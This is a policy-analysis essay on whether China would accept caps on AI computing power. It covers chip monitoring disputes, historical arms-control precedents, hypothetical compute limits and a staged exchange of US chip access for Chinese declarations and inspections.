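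Beijing had other reasons to make Nvidia look untrustworthy. Doubts about the H20 helped Huawei sell Ascends, and those doubts arose during trade negotiations. In November 2026, Bessent described a similar motive, saying that Chinese companies had ordered few of the stronger H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the summons was about security and how much was about industrial policy.

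The dispute still shows which functions Chinese officials are likely to reject. The CAC named both location tracking, which only reports on a chip, and remote shutdown, which disables it. Chinese regulators might therefore object even to a reporting function if the reports went to an American company.

Chinese officials do not object to monitoring data centres as such. Xiamen's hourly reports on each customer give local officials more information than Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gives American auditors. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) objected to Nvidia's H20 chip because of who would receive its data and who could shut it down remotely. The CAC would have less reason to object to a meter that Chinese engineers helped design and that sent the same readings to the Chinese and American governments.

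### What Chinese experts say

Beijing officially regards American chip controls as containment. In May 2025, after Washington warned that using Ascend chips might break American law, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who helped enforce the warning could be violating the country's law against foreign sanctions. A company in Malaysia could therefore face legal trouble from either government over the same chip.

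Some scholars make a milder version of the argument. He Weiwen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told Global Times in November 2026 that the two sides had to manage their differences over the new chip rules to keep relations from getting worse, and he asked Washington to act first. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now works on AI at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations were hindering cooperation on AI risks. She has long supported such cooperation, so her complaint was about the political climate, not safety rules.

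Chinese support for compute thresholds is clearest in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants called on governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of compute or capability. They also proposed red lines, such as a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. Signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu.

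Each government would have kept its own register under that proposal. At the next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the participants called for research on verification, which might eventually let states check one another's declarations of large training runs. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to set specific, verifiable red lines defined by how AI systems behave. None of the three statements proposed a numerical cap on compute.

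Yao and Zhang also signed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Some signatories of these statements advise the government, but they signed as individuals, and no Chinese ministry has adopted their proposals on training runs.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, expects Chinese engineering to make the chip controls matter less. He told *People's Daily* in June 2025 that there was no need to worry about chips, and that although Huawei's single chips were a generation behind, stacking and clustering could give results comparable to the best. In September 2025, Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua professor and senior figure in China's semiconductor association, urged Asian countries to stop depending on Nvidia's GPUs for AI. Ren was promoting his company's products and Wei was promoting his industry,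 and neither was discussing a treaty.

Chinese AI developers have been less confident. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He said American companies had 10 to 100 times as much compute and could use much of it for research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. At the same event, Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, warned that the gap might be widening.

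Benchmark results later in the year pointed the other way. China Daily quoted an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals, down from 15% at the start of 2026. Scores this close can result from clever use of scarce chips, and they are weak evidence of how much compute each side has left for research. Shanghai AI Laboratory has an interest on both sides of this question, because it helped write China's most detailed red lines and also trains large models.

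## Why would a country with less compute refuse a cap?

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so a cap ought to cost it more. Chinese officials have not publicly asked for one, though, and a state in China's position has a reasonable argument for refusing:

1. A freeze fixes the present ratio between the two stocks. This assumes that the limit on offer is a freeze, or works like one.
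2. The trailing state expects to grow, so a freeze costs it a better position later. This assumes that its stock will grow faster than the leader's in proportion. A stock that doubles while the leader's triples falls further behind.
3. Inspectors would show the leader how weak the trailing state is. This assumes that the leader does not already know and could use the knowledge.
4. The trailing state therefore does better to wait. This assumes that waiting is safe and that later terms will be no worse.

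The last assumption is doubtful if advanced AI is as dangerous as treaty advocates think. A disaster or a decisive American lead could come before any later negotiation, which might then never happen.

The argument about inspection has the most scholarship behind it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why even a state that means to comply may keep inspectors out. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government in a war or an arms race. If any access that is enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much, the two sides cannot make a deal. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. As a result, the inspectors could never reassure the world that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended.

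In China's case, the sensitive facts are the yields at SMIC and CXMT, from which American officials could work out which stage of production to restrict next. Harithas of CSIS expects a weaker power to hide its strengths as well, to avoid provoking a reaction while it is still vulnerable. He suggests that Beijing may have set a modest target for its national computing network for this reason, but he offers no evidence.

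### Five limits on the same two stocks

Suppose the United States has 25 units of compute and China has 1. McGuire estimates roughly this ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026, though the gap in installed chips is smaller. China could be catching up, with its stock doubling each year while the American stock grows by half, or falling behind, with the American stock doubling each year while China's grows by half.

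| Limit | Side it binds first | When it binds the other side | Likely objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 25 and 1 | Both, on signing | At the same time | China if it is catching up, the United States if China is falling behind |
| Fixed ratio of 25 to 1 | The side whose stock would grow faster | Never, while its own growth stays slower | The side that expects to gain |
| Equal ceiling of 10 units | United States, which must remove 15 units | After 3.3 years if China is catching up, 5.7 if it is falling behind | United States |
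| No training run larger than half a unit working for 100 days | United States | After 2.3 or 4 years, or at once if China pools half its chips | United States |
| Each side pauses when its models reach a set capability | United States | When Chinese models reach the same level | United States |

The row on training runs assumes that each country's largest run uses a tenth of its chips for 100 days. The largest American run would then be five times the limit, and the largest Chinese run a fifth of it. A cap on training runs would rule out the largest American runs but leave the rest of the American advantage in place. The United States could still do 50 runs at the limit at once, while China could do two, and American companies would still have 25 times as much compute for research and for serving users.

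A fixed ratio can hurt either side. If China is catching up, it would want 2 units after a year, but the treaty would allow it only 1.5. If it is falling behind, the United States would want 50 units but be allowed only 37.5. A ratio also doesn't limit the total. If both stocks doubled every year for three years, the United States would have 200 units and China 8, and 8 units might be enough to build something dangerous.

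China would have more reason than the United States to object to a capability pause if both countries had to stop as soon as either one reached the set level. China would have to stop below that level, and the pause would work like a freeze on what each side's models can do.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what happens when a leader pauses and a follower six months behind does not. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its progress at first comes from the leader's work, and that help fades as the gap closes. If both pause, the danger is that one resumes in secret. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a follower would need less than six months to reach the frozen frontier, down from 12.

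In Gan's main example, both sides benefit from keeping the pause for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a longer pause of five years. Gan's figures rest on assumed payoffs and an illustrative calibration, so the exact lengths are not reliable. But the mechanism is plausible, and it gives the leading country reason to insist that any capability pause also limit chips.

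### Japan and the naval ratio

The best-known fixed ratio comes from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which let the United States and Britain each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70% of the American total, which they thought was the least they needed for defence. American code-breakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that the Japanese government would accept 60%.

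Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure because he expected to do worse without a treaty. The navy already took up about a third of the national budget, and the United States could outbuild Japan whenever Congress chose to pay for it. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong.

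Other Japanese officers thought the ratio humiliating, and by the 1930s they had more influence. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. At the next naval conference it asked for the same upper limit for every navy. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegation walked out in January 1936.

Both decisions fit the argument for waiting, because Japan signed when its leaders expected to fall behind and left when they expected to gain. The second expectation was wrong, so a trailing state can reject a cap because of a bad forecast. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American fleet by about 70%, and the following year Japanese planners calculated that their navy would fall to about 30% of the American fleet's size by 1944.

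Fear of inspection played little part in the treaty on capital ships. Coe and Vaynman point out that governments could check capital ship construction through espionage, so the treaty needed no inspectors. But when the same powers discussed limits on all their forces, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses.

### China's record on nuclear limits

China has behaved like the trailing state in this argument at least twice. It kept testing nuclear weapons while diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and signed after finishing the tests it wanted for newer warheads. Its last announced test was on 29 July 1996, and it signed on 24 September. By then it had conducted 45 tests, and the United States more than 1,000. A test ban applies equally to every country, but it also preserves the differences in what they have learned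 from testing.

Verification of the nuclear test ban was still contentious. China wanted inspections to require approval by two-thirds of the treaty's executive council, and negotiators settled on 30 of 51 votes. The ban was nonetheless easier to accept than most limits because instruments in other countries can detect all but very small explosions. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

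In 2020 the first Trump administration asked China to join nuclear talks with Russia. The United States had about 3,750 warheads in its stockpile and China perhaps 300. China declined. Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would join at once if the Americans cut their arsenal to China's size, but that he knew they would not.

By waiting, China narrowed the American lead in nuclear warheads. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads by mid-2024, which cut the American lead from about twelve to one to six to one in four years. It expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Before the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, Trump said he expected to discuss denuclearisation with Xi and Putin, according to Financial Express' *China has no guardrails*.

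Inspection was probably a bigger obstacle to China accepting a nuclear cap than the fear of being locked into a smaller arsenal. New START, the treaty then in force between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and the same limit would have let China's arsenal grow fivefold. A small nuclear force survives a first strike partly because the attacker is unsure where the missiles are, and inspectors would have reduced that uncertainty.

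Revealing the location of chips is less risky. Satellites can already see the largest data centres, and a cluster stays useful after an adversary learns where it is, unless the adversary plans to attack it. The MIRI draft would permit military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort, so Chinese officials might not dismiss that possibility.

### The ozone treaty's grace period

Poorer countries came to accept the limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. Industrial countries, which had done most of the damage, had to act first.

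China and India stayed out at first despite the grace period. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes, and China joined the following year. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it. Industrial countries stopped nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of chemicals, by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and China closed its last large CFC plants in 2007.

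When some Chinese factories later went back to using one of the chemicals, scientists detected the emissions in air samples taken in South Korea and Japan. Emissions fell again after Chinese officials cracked down. Other countries could check compliance from outside, so the treaty did not depend on inspectors in Chinese factories.

The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay would not work for compute. In the worked example, a Chinese stock that doubled every year would grow from 1 unit to about 1,000 over those ten years. The delay was tolerable under the protocol because it came with a limit on use per person. An equivalent limit for compute would let China's stock grow freely until it reached a fixed level, which amounts to the equal ceiling in the table.

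The larger difference between CFCs and compute is rivalry. A country gained no military advantage from making more CFCs, and American chemical companies were well placed to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol shows that a trailing country will accept a limit that binds the leader first and comes with compensation, but it is much weaker evidence that a leader will offer a rival such a limit.

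### Why a state far behind might sign

The argument for waiting depends on the trailing state expecting to catch up. A state that expects to stay far behind should want a cap soon, because any limit that binds the leader first would slow the leader for years before the trailing state had to give up anything.

The argument that China would welcome limits on AI comes mostly from American opponents of a treaty. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that China strongly prefers such limits, both because it intends to cheat and because it is behind in models and hardware and would gain from slowing everyone else. The second reason would hold even if China complied.

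Their evidence that China actually wants limits is thin. The Chinese action plan that they cite contains no cap on compute.

American officials also worry that China wins concessions in negotiations by saying it is behind, a pattern the Los Angeles Times described. The newspaper's examples were China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration, both of which Washington now thinks put American companies at a disadvantage.

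A large gap in compute also means that inspectors would do most of their work in the country with more chips. Scher and Thiergart imagine a crisis in early 2026 in which an American company builds an AI able to do almost all remote work, China threatens war, and the two governments agree to slow American development. The United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips in this scenario, so inspectors mostly monitor American sites, and China may get older American models or a share of the economic gains. The crisis did not happen, but the reasoning about inspections still holds.

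### Which forecast Beijing believes

McGuire expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia in 2027. A Chinese planner who agreed might, like Katō in 1922, accept a ratio now to avoid a worse one later.

*Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), an Internet Governance Project essay that opposes American controls, presents the opposite view. It cites Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who believes China can use its other advantages to gather enough computing power whatever Washington does. Huang has a commercial interest in ending the controls, but a Chinese planner who agreed with him would want to wait before accepting a cap.

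How long China would have to wait is uncertain. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the present chokepoints will lose half their force in five to ten years, but they say an AI model largely wrote that section of their essay, so the figure needs a better source. Even in the high case of the earlier projection, China is no closer to the United States in 2030 than it was in 2025. Waiting would help China only if its output kept growing at the high case's pace into the 2030s, or if American growth fell well short of the projection.

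However, Beijing may not judge its prospects by chips. McGuire told a panel that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation, VOA reported. Chinese models are much closer to American ones than Chinese chip output is to Nvidia's. An official who looked mainly at models would think a freeze was badly timed, while one who looked at yields of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) might welcome it. Chinese industry leaders have publicly expressed both optimism and pessimism about the country's prospects.

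### Why the leader refuses an equal ceiling

President Trump has made keeping the American lead a condition of any new rules. In September 2026 he dismissed calls for guardrails from the heads of American AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). That month he also said he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

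Trump softened his position a little after the November midterm elections. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports an interview in which he said he did not "mind guardrails" but rejected rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position". He also complained that China has no guardrails, according to Financial Express. China does have many rules on AI, though they do not cap compute. In Shenzhen later that month, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported.

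Some American politicians disagree. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She did not say what China would have to do in return.

An equal ceiling would also create a security problem for the United States, apart from the loss of its lead. In Gan's model, a country six months behind the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute. The United States would then have far less time to respond to a secret Chinese advance, and deterring one would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Inspections would therefore have to be better under a cap that made the two countries' compute stocks more equal.

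China could make the same complaint about a freeze at 25 to 1, since a leader with that much compute could break out quickly. Gan assumes a fixed 12-month window for responding to a breakout by the leader. He adds that if this window also shrank as compute grew, it could become too short first, and the agreement would fail sooner.

Some Americans would rather preserve the ratio without a treaty. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) want export rules to keep America's total compute ahead, whereas the present rules try to keep China's chips a generation behind. China would have no say in that ratio, but it could narrow the gap whenever its own chip production allowed.

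A country that wants an advantage may still sign a treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that governments have usually pursued more than one at once, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Washington could therefore accept a freeze or a ratio that kept its lead, and Beijing might agree if it expected the gap to grow. The dialogue that Bessent described in November does not cover a freeze or a ratio.

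## Could Washington trade access to chips for verifiable limits?

China joined the ozone treaty only after richer countries agreed to help pay for the switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. On AI, the United States could offer technology instead of money, easing its controls on chips, memory or chipmaking tools if China accepted declarations, inspections or a cap on computing power. Washington has loosened and tightened its controls several times since 2025, but in return for loosening them it has sought money and calmer trade relations, not limits on AI.

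### Chips as a reward for joining

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an international arrangement modelled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to promote civilian uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. Members would regulate advanced AI at home under common safety standards. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, for example through cash or subsidised access to models and computing capacity. All would use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of access to advanced hardware and software.

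*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar Secure Chips Agreement. Its members could withhold the best chips from a "compute haven", a country that offers unregulated computing power.

Both proposals would work best on countries that cannot make AI chips. If the members expelled China, it would lose access to Nvidia's chips but still have Huawei's. O'Keefe argued that the United States had leverage because it and its allies contributed over 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain, though he noted that China was trying to build its own supply chain. He left open whether non-democracies could join.

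O'Keefe also warned that a state might collect benefits such as computing power or model weights and then abandon the agreement. This danger would be greatest in an exchange with China, because Washington's main rival would then have the chips.

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on any limit, so in their view Washington would be giving up chips for nothing. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, make the more practical objection that American officials struggle to check who uses a chip inside China, because owners can move it after import and hide behind shell companies. They add that each new layer of monitoring gives China more reason to rely on its own chips. The objection to monitoring is strongest against conditions that Washington imposes alone. Beijing might resent inspections less if it had negotiated them and they covered American data centres too,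 though nobody has tested this.

### What Washington has sold, and for what

President Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales also covered AMD's comparable MI325X and gave the US government a 25% share, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials would now consider each licence application on its merits instead of presuming refusal.

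| Condition | What it requires | Use in checking an AI limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Both are units that a cap could use |
| Volume | Shipments to China of at most half the equivalent shipments to US customers | Limits American chips only |
| Buyers | Customer screening, disclosure of remote users, restrictions on resale | A partial record of who uses the chips |
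| Testing | An independent laboratory in the United States checks performance and security | Confirms a chip's speed before export |
| American supply | No material delay to US orders and no loss of foundry capacity | None |
| Fee | A 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States | None |

Washington also uses the testing requirement to collect the fee. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but exporters must first bring the chips to the United States, where they owe the tariff. Direct shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The volume condition would probably tighten over time, because American data centres are already retiring their H200s.

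None of these conditions requires the Chinese government to declare its chips, admit inspectors or limit training. The terms also did not come out of talks on AI. According to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its draft conditions, Alibaba and ByteDance supplied edits, and the lawyer then explained the Chinese companies' position to US agencies. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) says it is unclear whether officials changed anything as a result.

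Exporters sought permission to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. The department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). An H200 has about the same peak computing speed as an H100, so the approved chips had roughly as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

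Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Reuters found no H200 deliveries to China by May, and that a Commerce official called shipments very few in July. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

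Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. That quarter's sales cannot have included all of them, since the price would then have been $4,000 each. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments to China but gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

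The chips in Hong Kong would have added about 30% to China's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025. Beijing kept them out while Chinese companies were short of chips. It had also reportedly tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70:30. Tang and Tran conclude that Beijing may use H200s as a stopgap until domestic production grows.

The trade talks of 2025 offer a closer precedent for a negotiated exchange. After the talks, Washington suspended a rule that extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies. The suspension was for one year, until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). A compute agreement could also grant relief that expires unless both sides renew it.

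### The limit on rented compute

In November 2026 Washington unilaterally limited the compute available to Chinese developers. Its new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to The National Law Review. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak speed, those chips would need 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and nearly 11 years to perform 10²⁶.

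The threshold applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share workloads, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a cluster between buildings. The rule also covers chips already installed, if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. Some operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will review each request separately, according to VOA. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

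The legal basis for restricting remote access is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export. The department now says that providing such services to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Its own announcement attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. If a court rejected the rule, Washington would have less to offer in a negotiation.

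### What relief is worth, and for how long

The Chinese developer Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American companies have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule when the new US chip rule took effect on 19 November, so the rule cannot explain the original delay. However, it could push the release into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

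Moonshot's case is better evidence about compute, because the company rents its chips and prefers overseas providers. If it lost all of those providers, its Kimi K4 model might not appear until about the middle of 2027, a year after K3, and a source said capacity in China could not make up the loss. Moonshot is looking for suppliers in Europe. It also gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the one-year interval is a worst-case forecast. They suggest that relief from the restrictions might save a company like Moonshot six months per model.

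Officials in Beijing may value the same relief less. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed the move to domestic chips. For a government that wants that move, some of Washington's restrictions create useful pressure.

The value of relief also depends on how fast Chinese output grows. The table compares an offer of 1 million H200s a year with domestic production in the two cases projected earlier.

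| Year | Domestic output, low case (millions of H100e) | 1 million H200s would add | Domestic output, high case (millions of H100e) | 1 million H200s would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.5 | 200% | 2.3 | 43% |
| 2028 | 1.5 | 67% | 4.9 | 20% |
| 2030 | 1.5 | 67% | 22 | 5% |

In the low case, the offer is worth most in 2027, after Huawei's foreign memory runs out, and is still worth a lot in 2030. In the high case, it becomes almost worthless. Park cites a Bernstein forecast that Chinese capacity will exceed total domestic demand by 2028. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the 55% share the same forecast gives domestic chips in 2027, or with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's memory supply.

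Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, Beijing will have less reason to accept limits in exchange for American chips. American negotiators should therefore make an offer soon if they expect China's chips to improve quickly, but can wait if they expect slow progress.

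### Chips, memory, tools or rented time

A good concession for Washington is one that China wants, that does little to build up Chinese chipmaking and that Washington can take back.

| Concession | What China keeps if Washington withdraws it | Effect on Chinese chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | The models it has trained | Small, and developers keep using Nvidia's software |
| Finished chips | The chips, until they wear out | Mixed: Huawei loses orders but gains time to expand |
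| HBM | Unused stacks and finished Ascends | Raises Huawei's output at once, but takes customers from CXMT |
| Servicing of tools | Working machines, with yields expected to fall in 12 to 18 months | Keeps existing fabs productive |
| New tools | Machines that can make chips for years | Adds lasting capacity |

Rented compute is the easiest form of access to withdraw, because the provider already meters each customer and can cut off access immediately. Under the November rule, Washington can offer it by granting licences. It would help Moonshot far more than SMIC. But Beijing would be accepting dependence on machines it does not control, and might concede little in return.

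HBM is closer to what Beijing wants, since its negotiators asked for it in 2025, but it is an inefficient way to supply compute. To match the arithmetic performance of 1 million H200s, Huawei would need 10 to 12.5 million stacks at the packaging yield assumed earlier, nearly as many as Chinese firms stockpiled before the controls. Beijing would benefit because the logic, design and software would be Chinese.

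That benefit is also why Washington objects. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), the memory and tool controls of December 2024 were meant to hinder China's development of its own chip industry. Selling new tools would undo those controls most completely. If Washington offered anything in this area, servicing existing machines for a fixed term would be safer than selling more.

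Concessions also affect one another. Tang and Tran expect Chinese companies to rent less American compute if they can buy more H200s, and to turn to smugglers if renting becomes harder. An agreement would need a single limit covering both bought and rented compute, or companies would use whichever was less restricted.

### A staged exchange

Washington could reduce the risk by offering reversible relief in exchange for early declarations and keeping lasting relief for access to factories. The numbers below are illustrative.

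| Stage | What China does | How Washington checks | What Washington grants | What China keeps if it quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first six months | Declares every cluster of 10,000 or more accelerators | Satellite images and visits to 20 sites | Licences to rent 200,000 H100e abroad | Models trained on them |
| 2, next six months | Lists chips by model at every site above 1,000 H100e | Random visits and Nvidia's sales records | 200,000 H200s | 200,000 H200s |
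| 3, second year | Admits inspectors to chip testing, memory stacking and packaging | Counts of dies and stacks that must match | 400,000 more H200s | 600,000 H200s |
| 4, from the third year | Accepts a cap on new chips, including Ascends | Annual accounts | Up to 5 million HBM stacks a year, counted under the cap | The H200s, unused HBM and Ascends made with it |

If China listed the 42 such clusters it had completed by the end of 2025 and four of the entries were false, inspectors who visited 20 sites picked at random would have about a 93% chance of checking at least one false entry. They would need satellites to find any sites missing from the list.

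In Stage 2, owners who declared smuggled chips would be admitting that they had bought them illegally. Without an amnesty, the declarations would probably omit these chips, and Washington would give up little by offering one.

The H200s in stages 2 and 3 equal the number reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. They could support 20 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations each, so a Chinese withdrawal after stage 3 would be a real loss for Washington but would not close the gap between the two countries. The HBM in stage 4 would be enough each year for Ascends equivalent to 400,000 to 500,000 H100s. Annual deliveries matter because China would have nothing to lose by quitting after the final shipment.

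Beijing would also want American declarations at each stage. Washington has no register to draw them from, so preparing them might delay the first tranche.

### Where the exchange could break down

Washington could not recall chips it had sold, and it could not easily track H200s because Nvidia's signed checks do not cover that generation. If China quit the deal, Washington's remaining penalty would be to stop later deliveries, repairs and updates. Selling Blackwell chips instead would make tracking easier and give China more to lose by quitting.

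Concessions that Washington can easily withdraw are hard for China to rely on. Washington reversed its H20 ban within months, and Nvidia stopped its licensed H200 shipments in their first year. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that a promise of compute in the third year of a deal would be kept, and so refuse to let inspectors into SMIC in the second year in exchange for it.

Congress could make those doubts worse. The president can license chips without its approval, as he did in January, but Congress can pass a law that forbids the sales, and a formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. Opposition comes from both parties. Mast, who published the approvals, is a Republican. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) reports that in November Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Republican senator Pete Ricketts criticised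 the administration or Nvidia over chips and national security. Michael McCaul, a House Republican, expects chip export legislation to win bipartisan support in the next Congress.

A single scandal might stop the deliveries. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the military obtained H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist. Under a staged exchange, Washington would have to decide whether such a case broke the agreement or only a licence, and the two governments should agree on how to tell the difference before the first shipment.

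A deal would give the Chinese AI developers Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance more compute, while the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT would have to admit foreign inspectors and reveal their yields. Beijing could order the chipmakers to comply, but it has shown with the H200 that it will put them ahead of its AI developers.

The exchange would also fail to limit China's compute if it covered only the chips that Washington supplied. In both the low and high cases of the earlier projection, Chinese-made chips provide about 80% of the compute in China at the end of 2030, up from about half at the end of 2025. Even perfect tracking of every H200 would then cover only a small part of the total, so the declarations in stage 2 would have to include Ascends before any H200s entered China.
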